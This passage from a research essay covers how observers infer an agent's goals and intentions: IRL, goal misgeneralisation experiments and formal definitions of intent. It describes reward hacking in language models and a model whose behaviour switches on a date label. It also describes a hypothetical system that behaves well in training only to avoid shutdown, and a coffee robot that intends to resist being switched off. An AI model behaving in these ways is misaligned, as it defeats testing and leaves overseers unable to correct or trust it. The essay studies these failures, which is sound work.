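Both cars therefore go fast with probability 0.608. After a thousand such passages, the observer will know that probability accurately but still can't tell which car it is. Varying the time at stake doesn't help either, as long as something hides the kerb, because w and the estimated risk affect the choice only through their product. Even a car with w = 20 that overestimates the risks tenfold would behave in the same way.

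Removing the van makes the two cars behave differently, if we assume for simplicity that the true risks stay the same. The careful car can now see the kerb and estimates the risks correctly, so its chance of going fast falls to 0.057. The hasty car already estimated them correctly, so its chance stays at 0.608.

| Car | w | Chance of going fast with the van there | Chance with the van gone |
|---|---|---|---|
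| Hasty | 200 | 0.608 | 0.608 |
| Careful, misled by the van | 2000 | 0.608 | 0.057 |
| Careful, with faulty risk software | 2000 | 0.608 | 0.608 |

If a tester considers the hasty car and the misled careful car equally likely, one fast passage without the van raises the probability of the hasty car to 91%, while three slow passages lower it to 7%. But the tester must first think of the van as a possible cause. If the car underestimates risk because of a software fault, removing the van won't slow it down. Slowing down once the view is clear shows that the car was misinformed, but a car that keeps speeding may be hasty or misinformed about something else.

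In an essay for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe the same confusion in people. Somebody walks to a café that has already closed. If an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm assumes the person knew the opening hours, it will infer that they wanted a walk. An observer can also misjudge an agent's abilities and infer that it strongly prefers not to do something it can't do.

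An agent may also have accurate information but ignore part of it. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane without knowing what a bike lane is. A naive observer might think the pedestrian is trying to get hit. The paper uses the term *construal* for the simplified picture of the world that a person plans with, and it proposes that an observer infer the construal and the reward function together.

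They tested this in simulated grids with two goals, one pink and one yellow. Large blue blocks stood in the way, but walkers could pass through "notches", which were squares of lighter blue in the blocks. Some simulated walkers knew this, and others treated every block as solid. In each group, some walkers preferred the pink goal and others the yellow one. This made four combinations of belief and preference, and each produced a path through each of three grids.

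The hard case was a walker that preferred the pink goal but ignored the notches. In one grid it could reach pink without them, and it went there. In the other two it couldn't, so it settled for yellow. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumed that every walker knew about the notches, inferred with high confidence from these visits that the walker preferred yellow. The algorithm that also inferred the construal correctly identified the preference for pink. The useful evidence came from the grid where ignoring the notches made no difference, since a walker that preferred yellow would have gone to yellow there too.

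Rane and colleagues showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hard case, 70% correctly answered that the walker preferred pink, and in the other three cases 98% or 99% were right. The human answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the joint algorithm and at 0.76 with those of the standard one, though a correlation over only four cases doesn't mean much. The instructions had told participants that some walkers might overlook the notches, so the experiment shows that people can use such a hint, but not that they would have considered that possibility without it.

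The paper also gives an upper limit on how much worse an observer can do by ignoring the construal. This limit is proportional to the largest reward, to the gap between the real environment and the one the agent imagines, and to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises this last term from 90 to 9,900, so misreading an agent's beliefs can do far more damage if the agent plans far ahead.

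In these grids, an algorithm inferred a person's values. People testing a car can make the same mistake when they infer the car's values. A car's software may not distinguish someone waiting to cross from someone waiting for a bus. If the car drives past both at full speed, a tester who assumes that the software makes the distinction will conclude that it gives no weight to people who want to cross. Rane and colleagues knew that the notches were the only thing a walker might overlook. On a real street, the software might overlook countless things, and they acknowledge that a simple built-in list of possibilities would not be enough.

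### When nobody knows how well the agent chooses

Any estimate of w also depends on the rationality parameter β. At the original crosswalk, a 0.608 chance of going fast fits three cars equally well: one with w = 200 and β = 0.2, one with w = 396 and β = 1, and one that gives collisions no weight, with β = 0.11. Observing the car at another crosswalk, where going fast saves only 1 second, helps distinguish these cases, because the three cars go fast there with probabilities of 0.46, 0.07 and 0.53, respectively.

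This works only if the agent is noisily rational, and people often deviate from their best option systematically. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a student who has nine days to finish a tedious task and starts on the last one. After six days, an IRL algorithm that allowed for random mistakes assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the algorithm's estimate of how much she cared jumped back to its starting value, because it now treated the whole record as noise. Another version allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to give immediate unpleasantness disproportionate weight, and never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

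That fix depended on knowing which bias to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing anything about how the agent chooses. They describe an agent as a reward function paired with a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A pair fits if its planner, given its reward function, produces the policy the agent follows.

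For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three absurd pairs of planner and reward function, which they call degenerate. The table adds a fourth, which takes a sensible account of the agent and reverses both its planner and its reward function.

| Planner | Reward function | Why the pair fits |
|---|---|---|
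| Produces the observed policy, whatever the reward function | Zero for everything | The reward function has no influence |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | The agent's actual action always scores highest |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | The agent's actual action always scores lowest |
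| Reverses the reward function before planning sensibly | The sensible reward function with its sign flipped | The two reversals cancel out |

For the careful car, the sign-flipped pair describes a car that likes collisions and delay but tends to choose whatever gives it less of them. In the noisily rational formula, this means flipping the sign of β and of every utility. These changes cancel, so the probability of going fast is still 0.057, and the probabilities at every other crosswalk are also unchanged. Testing the car at new crosswalks therefore can't rule out the pair, whereas testing in new environments could settle the value of square y in the maze.

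Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single out the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so these are among the simplest pairs that fit. Simplicity can't separate the sensible pair from the sign-flipped one either, because the sign-flipped pair needs little more than two extra minus signs.

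Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give supporting arguments but no proof. A sensible account of a person would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people are willing to pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, so an account of somebody's values includes choices that the behaviour alone doesn't settle. The simplicity results also assume a programming language in which operations such as flipping a sign are short. The sensible pair could have the shortest description in an artificial language, but the designer of that language would already have to know which pair is the sensible one.

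The observer in this argument knows the agent's complete policy and its environment, which is far more than any real observer knows. That makes the conclusion stronger, because there is nothing left to observe. But the observer assumes nothing about the planner, and nobody interprets behaviour that way in practice. An observer needs beliefs about what counts as a plausible goal or as roughly rational behaviour, but can't derive them from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs *normative assumptions*. One example is that β is positive, so that the agent tends to choose what it values more. People often agree when they judge one another's motives, which suggests that they share many such assumptions.

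Steinhardt and Evans describe a man who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment were available. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behavior in a wide range of situations. Other people, knowing about addiction, may still believe that he is addicted and doesn't value smoking. An algorithm would not reach that view even if it watched him in an endless series of random situations.

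This ambiguity matters little for predicting behaviour, because two pairs of planner and reward function that produce the same policy give the same predictions everywhere. It matters when someone acts on the reward function alone. An assistant that relied on the sign-flipped reward function for a person would try to give that person everything they dislike. It also matters when someone repairs only one half of an agent. If a car's reward function favours collisions and only its faulty planner prevents them, a better planner would make the car deadly.

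### What changes when engineers can look inside

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about people, whose planners nobody can read, but in an appendix they consider an agent whose program is available. A poker player calls a bet, either to win the money or to flatter her opponent by letting him win it. In this hand, the two goals are exact opposites. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. Another estimates it from the opponent's behaviour and calls if that chance is below one half. Both programs call, but the code shows which goal she has, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance.

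Some cars have separate software for detecting people, estimating risk and choosing a speed, so their engineers can examine each part. If the log shows an estimated risk of 0.001 where the true risk was 0.01, the engineers can learn from a single pass that the car underestimated the risk, which a bystander could not have learned from watching it pass a thousand times. The trade-off weight may be a number in a file. Engineers can also test the risk software on its own by running it on recorded scenes whose outcomes they know.

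Code also makes the sign-flipped pair easier to understand. Planning software commonly assigns a cost to each outcome, with a high number for a collision, and picks the plan with the lowest total. If those numbers were read as rewards, the same software would be a planner that seeks the worst outcome under a function that rewards collisions. This causes no confusion because everyone involved knows that the numbers are costs. But if somebody copied the table of costs into a program that picks the highest total, that program would favor plans that lead to collisions.

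So the impossibility result applies to a built system only if the observer ignores everything except its behaviour. But the engineers still add a normative assumption, that each part does what its designers meant it to do. This assumption is better founded than any we have about people, because somebody designed the parts and can check them one at a time.

This advantage shrinks if the car runs on a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking. Such a network has no file containing w and no variable labelled as risk. Researchers can record its internal activity, but they first have to work out what that activity represents. This is the same problem as with the poker player's variable, but usually harder. Researchers can also examine the training records, but they can't use them to tell the intended goal from one that merely coincided with it during training.

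### Mistaking means for ends

Even if an agent is well informed and chooses well, it does some things only for the sake of something else. A person who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use this example to distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which help them get something else. If the person dislikes vegetables, an assistant that confuses the two will cook more of them when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

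Giving an AI system some reward for useful intermediate steps, to guide it towards the goal, can lead to the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues construct an environment with three states in which this happens. In the *common state*, the agent earns 0 points per step. It rarely succeeds when it tries to leave, but when it does, it reaches the *instrumental goal*, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move on to the *terminal goal*, which earns a large reward and sends the agent back to the common state.

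Suppose the large reward is 20 points and the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns about 0.19 points per step on average. The worst policy is to stay at the instrumental goal forever, which loses 1 point per step.

The instrumental goal has a negative reward but a high long-term *value*, because the 20 points are only one move away. In this example its value exceeds that of the common state by about 18.6 points, and the terminal goal's does so by about 19.8. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward function *conflates* reward and value if, apart from units and an added constant, it has the form

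learned reward = (1 − d) × true reward + d × value

where d is the degree of conflation. With these numbers, a d of 7% is enough to cause the failure. The instrumental goal now appears to earn about 0.4 points per step, and the agent can stay there as long as it likes. Going on to the terminal goal would bring in about 20 points, but then the agent would usually be stuck in the common state for a long time, so the average would be only about 0.2. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal and gets the worst possible true result. If the large reward is 200 points and the chance of leaving is 0.1%, a d of less than 1% has the same effect.

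Marklund and colleagues also explain how the conflation can arise. Researchers often learn a reward function by asking people which of two short pieces of behaviour they prefer, and assuming that people judge only the rewards within each piece. But people also consider where each piece leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this, and each piece is a single step, the learned reward function equals the value function up to a constant. The same mistake can occur in IRL, because many IRL methods, as Cao and colleagues point out, tacitly treat the observed agent as short-sighted. Such methods attribute an action's later benefits to the action itself.

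The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures when an agent can't return often to high-reward states and can easily remain in states that are valuable but have below-average rewards. They cite one real case, an agent that other researchers had trained on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function. To complete the level, the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Instead, it stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the learned function rewarded being there.

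The car slows down at the crosswalk to avoid collisions. A tester who mistakenly concludes that it values slowing down for its own sake will still predict its behaviour correctly at every ordinary crosswalk. But if an engineer trained a second car to maximise this inferred reward, that car might creep back and forth in front of waiting pedestrians to collect more of it. The tester could notice the mistake at a crosswalk with a footbridge, where a car that slows down to protect people has no reason to do so because everybody crosses above the road.

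Ordinary measures of accuracy may not reveal the problem, because such crosswalks are rare. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could get every day right, but a few small errors in how it represents the person's plan would make it score worse than the wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that a more detailed record would reliably favour the right model, even if people who work towards a goal do the work differently from people who enjoy it. They suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward. In this example, that could mean offering the person a short cut to the goal on day 50 and seeing whether they take it.

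## Why good behaviour does not prove shared goals

An agent's behaviour may fit several reward functions, so an observer may infer the wrong one. Similarly, the rewards an agent receives while learning by trial and error may fit several goals, and it may learn one that its designers did not intend.

*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Take the car that slowed at every crosswalk in a test town because each one had a speed bump. Suppose it was also trained in that town, where it was rewarded for slowing down at crosswalks and there were no other bumps. "Slow down at crosswalks" and "slow down at speed bumps" then lead to the same actions throughout training, so both earn the full reward. If the car learned the second goal, it will pass a crosswalk without a bump at full speed but still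 keep its lane and stop at red lights, because its driving skills are intact.

The reward in this example was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes such cases from *goal misspecification*, where the training objective fails to capture what people want. A company that rewarded its car only for short journeys could find that error by rereading the reward function, but this would not reveal the problem with the bumps.

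### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues published the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a neural network on 100,000 computer-generated levels of CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

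An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and also tested the agent with an invisible coin. The agent scored almost the same as with a visible one, so it was probably collecting coins by accident in both cases.

Varying the coin's position during training prevented most of the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coin over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The 100,000 original levels varied only in their enemies and obstacles, so the coin was always at the end.

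"Run to the end" is still ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall or simply going right. Langosco and colleagues separated these two goals by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But a second part of the network, the *critic*, estimated how much reward was still to come, and its estimate was highest just before the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to that estimate. An engineer who looked inside the agent and took the critic's estimates for its goal would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall. What such an agent can be said to intend depends on how intention is defined.

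### Keys, cheese and a misleading partner

In another of their games, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses each key to open one chest, earning a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in a corner of the screen. Marklund and colleagues described the same confusion of means and ends, but here the agent had learned it from a correct reward.

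Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or is rewarded more often. For example, an agent trained to open chests learned to collect keys, which were easier to get than opened chests. But it's hard to predict which features will be simple for a network to learn. When the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, and the designers could reasonably have wanted either.

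All of these games were designed to produce the failure, but Shah and colleagues also found it in an agent that a different team had built for other purposes. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it doesn't know at first. It earns a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it, even though following was not itself rewarded.

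Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually score 0 or 1. The agent could observe its rewards, so it had the information to notice that something was wrong. But the partner had never been wrong in training, so visiting the spheres in the right order had always meant the same thing as visiting them in the partner's order.

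When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map. This was an ordinary failure of competence, and it did much less damage.

### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

A low score alone doesn't show which kind of failure has occurred. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues used a method from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. It compares two descriptions of the same behaviour. A *device* follows a fixed rule that says what to do in response to each input. An *agent* has a goal and usually takes the best step towards it. The observer calculates how probable the observed path is under each description, averaging over all the rules or all the goals under consideration. If the two descriptions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

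P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

Knowing an agent's goal can make a long path probable, because nearly every step follows from that goal. A rule that responds only to what is directly ahead has to match the same path turn by turn.

Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. The devices could see only what was in front of them. The possible goals were every accessible square, plus "wherever the goal really is". In the table, misfit is the negative logarithm of the path's probability, so a lower number means a better fit.

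| Behaviour | Misfit as agent | Misfit as device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest route to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Takes the shortest route to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves randomly unless it happens upon a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Takes the shortest route to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

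The second row shows goal misgeneralisation and the third shows incompetence. Both systems would earn little reward, but the method classifies only the one in the second row as an agent. The top row shows a limit that testers should know about. As long as the goal stays in its usual place, "go to that square" and "go to the goal" predict the same path, so the comparison can show that the agent has a goal but not which of the two it is.

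These results are weaker evidence than the four-digit probabilities make them seem. The researchers scripted all four behaviours, and random steps are about the easiest kind of incompetence to recognise. They also acknowledge that sensible prior beliefs about an agent's possible goals are hard to define, and that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments.

The result also depends on the observer's choice of rules and goals. Orseau and colleagues discuss three examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's curved path more simply than a desire to reach the ground does. For a computer that plays Go, "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than a list of its internal weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple.

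The car that slows at speed bumps is closer to the thermostat. It may only be following a rule, "brake when there is a bump ahead". Or it may be protecting its suspension, in which case it should also slow for potholes and may steer around a bump if there is room. *Discovering Agents* describes agents as systems that adapt in this way, so that they would act differently if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent in this sense, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

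Shah and colleagues count any task that a model performs well in a given setting as a goal consistent with its behaviour there, whether or not the model represents that goal internally. They class a failure in a new setting as one of goals only if the model could have achieved the intended goal there, if necessary after a little retraining. By this standard, a car that doesn't slow for pedestrians has a goal problem only if it could easily have learned to do so. If it can't detect them without a bump to alert it, the problem is one of capability.

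### Language models with the right answer and the wrong goal

The agents in most of these experiments were small networks in simple games. Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. It had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

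*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) reports a closer counterpart to CoinRun. The researchers trained language models on multiple-choice maths problems where the correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the model chose A 94% of the time. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided this failure, but size alone didn't determine which models failed.

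Some of the models that failed could still do the maths. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that the difference between two prices was $2, which was option D, but then answered A. A second language model, acting as judge, found that Qwen2.5-3B reasoned correctly and then chose the wrong option in 66% of the test questions. A stricter check, which only looked for the right number in the reasoning, gave a figure of 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but by either measure many of the wrong answers were not failures of arithmetic.

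Mishra and colleagues also asked the models to help choose a career, with "earning money by killing people" as option A and honest work as option B. The most susceptible model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts. An observer who saw only these answers might conclude that it had appalling values. When the researchers swapped the two options, it never chose killing. This was a single question, but it shows how badly an observer can misjudge a model's values if the situation never changes. The rule "choose A" roughly fits both results, and it is so simple that, in Orseau and colleagues' terms, this model may be better described as a device than as an agent.

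In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that behave differently depending on a label. The questions were the same except that each began with either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The researchers first trained a small model to imitate two characters, one who answered only A questions and one who answered only B questions. Then they rewarded it for correct answers to A questions. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero because it now refused to answer them. The same pattern appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters. The set-up is artificial and does not measure how often such failures arise on their own, but it shows that a model can succeed in training and still fail completely on identical questions under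 a different label, even though it is able to answer them.

### Whether wide testing makes goals unnecessary

Suppose a tester has watched a self-driving car slow down at 300 crosswalks, all with speed bumps, and predicts that it will also slow down at one without a bump. The 300 observations fit that prediction and its opposite equally well. To justify the prediction, the tester has to assume that the car was slowing for people crossing rather than for the bumps. The main argument for inferring intentions is that good behaviour supports a prediction about new situations only when combined with an assumption about what the agent is trying to do.

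A sceptic can reply that the tester should test more widely, and that nobody needs to discuss the car's goals if it slows at crosswalks with and without bumps, by day and by night, in twenty towns. The effect of moving the coin in 2% of levels supports this reply, since a small amount of the right variety had a large effect. Shah and colleagues report a similar result for an agent that collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. An agent trained on games of 25 steps kept collecting shields in longer games after it had destroyed the monsters, when it should have been collecting apples, but an agent trained on games of 100 steps did not make this mistake.

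It is hard to choose tests that vary in the right way. If one crosswalk in a thousand lacks a bump and the tester chooses 300 at random, there is a 74% chance that all of them have bumps. With 3,000 crosswalks, the chance falls to 5%. But if every crosswalk the tester can reach has a bump, more tests won't help. Testers often need a guess about an agent's goal to decide what to vary. Langosco and colleagues, for example, moved the coin because they suspected that the agent was not pursuing it.

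It is possible to search without such a guess. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained simulated mice to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mice kept going to the corner until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a second game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. The researchers then used an algorithm to select mazes in which the mouse's *regret* was high, meaning that it scored far below the best possible result. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the algorithm found those mazes and trained the mouse on more of them. With this method, 1% was enough in the corner game too.

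An agent whose worst-case regret is as low as possible will also provably do as well as possible in any mixture of the situations considered. This is the best support for the sceptic, because minimising worst-case regret doesn't depend on specifying the wrong goal. But it requires an estimate of the best possible result. In a version of the keys-and-chests game, one variant of the method estimated this from the agent's own best attempts and did worse than ordinary training. A search also can't select a situation the simulator can't produce, and someone has to know what the right behaviour in a situation would be.

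*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained to predict whether computer code is correct, using labels that are always right. The agent may learn to predict whether the code is correct or what a human engineer would say about it. These goals lead to different predictions only on code that fools the engineer, so the engineer's judgement can't show which goal the agent has.

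The sceptic is right that a tester doesn't always need the word "goal". To predict what the car will do at a crosswalk without a bump, the tester only needs to know that its braking depends on bumps. Describing a goal is more useful when the agent can pursue the same outcome in many ways. The sphere-visiting agent followed its partner through newly generated worlds full of obstacles, and a tester can predict its route in the next world much more easily from knowing that it follows its partner than from a list of its past turns.

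Testing is least informative if the agent can recognise tests. Shah and colleagues imagine a capable system that has a different goal from its designers but knows that they may shut it down if it misbehaves. During training, it would act exactly like a system that shared their goal. This case is hypothetical, but Barzdukas and colleagues built a simple model whose behaviour depends on the date given with a question. Training it on questions marked 2025 improved its answers to those, but it still did badly on questions marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 did not help with 2027. Because the date was only a label, the researchers could write "2027" on a question and see the failure in advance. Nobody can test a car on next year's roads this way, so a forecast of how it will behave on them has to rest partly on a claim about what it is responding to or trying to achieve.

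## Defining what an agent intends

To check whether a car was trying to save time, testers first need to know what would make that true. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe connected intentional action with the question "Why?", in the sense that calls for a reason. If a driver doesn't slow down at a crosswalk and explains that she wanted to catch a train, she has named her intention. If she says she didn't know a pedestrian was there, she did not endanger the pedestrian intentionally.

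Another philosopher, Michael Bratman, emphasised commitment. As Ferreira (2026) summarises his view in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, intentions are more than desires because they limit what a person goes on to consider and keep behaviour organised over time. Somebody who intends to catch the 9:15 train stops thinking about the 9:45 and works out how to reach the station. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which also follows Bratman, adds that agents need not intend all the side effects they expect. A passenger running for the train expects to get out of breath, but that isn't why they're running.

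These ideas have proved hard to turn into a formula. Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, who wrote a well-known book on multi-agent systems, called the attempt the road to hell, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) still describes agreement on a formal definition as an open problem. A car usually can't answer the question "Why?", so several researchers instead calculate whether the agent would have chosen differently if a particular outcome had not depended on its choice.

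### Outcomes that would change the choice

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) applied such a calculation to the trolley problem, a thought experiment from moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. Hank can throw a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. He would still throw the switch if nobody were on the side track, but he would have no reason to if the five people were not on the main track. He therefore intends to save the five, and the one death is a foreseen side effect.

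In another version, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley will stop only if it hits the man on the loop. Hank needs the trolley to hit the man, so he intends the impact, although he would be just as satisfied if the man survived. People judge throwing the switch less permissible in this version, even though the number of deaths is the same.

The researchers also asked 100 people about 11 simpler cases, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on the tracks. Hank always threw the switch, and participants said whether he did it in order to kill whoever was on the side track. They were most likely to say yes when throwing the switch killed at least as many people as it saved, or when it killed his brother. A model of an observer who was unsure what Hank cared about matched all the judgements with a correlation of 0.97. The model had five adjustable parameters, so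 the correlation measures how well it fitted these answers, not how well it would predict new ones. People evidently inferred Hank's intention partly from what they assumed he valued. An observer at the crosswalk who has no idea what cars generally value could not rely on such assumptions.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention using causal models. These models consist of variables and equations that describe how each variable depends on others, so a researcher can set one variable to a chosen value and calculate what follows. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

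That rough test fails when an agent has two reasons to act and either would be enough. Suppose Louis plants a bomb under a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and he wants both of them dead. If Rufus were certain to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. If Sibella were certain to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. By the rough test, he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if they were certain to happen anyway, would leave him with no reason to plant the bomb. That set contains both deaths. If Louis wants only Rufus dead, the set contains only Rufus's death, and Sibella's is a side effect.

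The verdict also depends on which alternatives the observer considers. In one of their examples, a man can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. Each life saved is worth 10 to him, and the trouble of any rescue counts as −1. Rescuing Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes, which counts as −10.5. He saves George, for a total of 9 instead of 8.5. If the observer compares this only with doing nothing, the man counts as intending to save George. If the observer also considers the rescue of Tom and Jim, the man counts as intending to spare his shoes as well. A tester at the crosswalk should therefore include among the alternatives what a considerate driver would do.

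The modeler must also choose how finely to divide up events. In the loop version of the trolley problem, Hank intends the impact but not the death only if the model has a separate variable for each. If a single variable stands for both, he intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate when the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

### Guaranteeing the outcome under another action

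Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) built on this work in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. By their definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make that action as good for the agent as the one it chose.

Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. If Bob could get the money without a fire, he would not want to start one, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so the loss of her car was a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

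The definition also covers means. Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee, which requires it to get beans, operate an espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. It intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if somebody guaranteed it the beans. It likewise intends to prevent its own shutdown, because it would stop resisting if it were certain to stay on. Instrumental goals like this one matter for safety because a harmless task can produce a dangerous goal that nobody gave the agent.

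The formal version compares the policy that the agent followed with an alternative policy. For a set of outcomes Y, it requires that

expected utility of the policy followed ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with the outcomes in Y fixed as the followed policy would have produced them

The agent intends the outcomes in Y if this inequality holds and no smaller set would satisfy it. Ward and colleagues add that the calculation should fix an outcome only in the circumstances where the agent meant to cause it. They imagine a spy who sends signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. If a signal gets lost and a submarine chooses the minefield at random, the spy did not intentionally cause its choice, because it would have happened whatever he did.

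Both sides of the inequality use the agent's own beliefs. In an old philosophical example, a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan makes him so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was.

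Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision was a cause of that outcome according to its own picture of the world. The outcome must also lie on a causal path from the decision to the agent's utility. A car that gives collisions no weight (w = 0) therefore can't intend one, because a collision wouldn't affect its utility.

Ward and colleagues also correct two faults in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition, which required an intended outcome to be the best of those the agent considers possible. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos, earns points when people watch, and shows them addictive content. It earns the most points when a user falls asleep with the app running, although it can't make anyone fall asleep. Under the earlier definition, the algorithm intends only the outcome in which the user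 is asleep, which it can't influence. It doesn't intend to keep a waking user watching, even though that is why it chose the addictive content. Under the new definition, it does intend to keep a waking user watching, and it doesn't intend the outcome in which the user is asleep.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who loses 1 point by studying. Studying gets her good grades, worth 10 points, and the grades get her a job, also worth 10. If somebody guaranteed her the grades, the job would follow and she would have no reason to study. If somebody guaranteed her only the job, she would still study for the grades. The smallest set of outcomes that would remove her reason to study therefore contains only the grades, so she counts as not intending to get the job, which seems wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment. But Ward and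 colleagues also require the smallest set, so an observer who uses their definition without such a variable will get the same result.

### What the cars at the crosswalk intend

The definition can now be applied to the crosswalk, where a slow passage takes 12 seconds with a collision risk of 0.001 and a fast one takes 8 seconds with a risk of 0.01. For the hasty car (w = 200), passing fast is worth −10 and passing slowly −12.2. Suppose that somebody guarantees it an 8-second passage even if it slows down. Then

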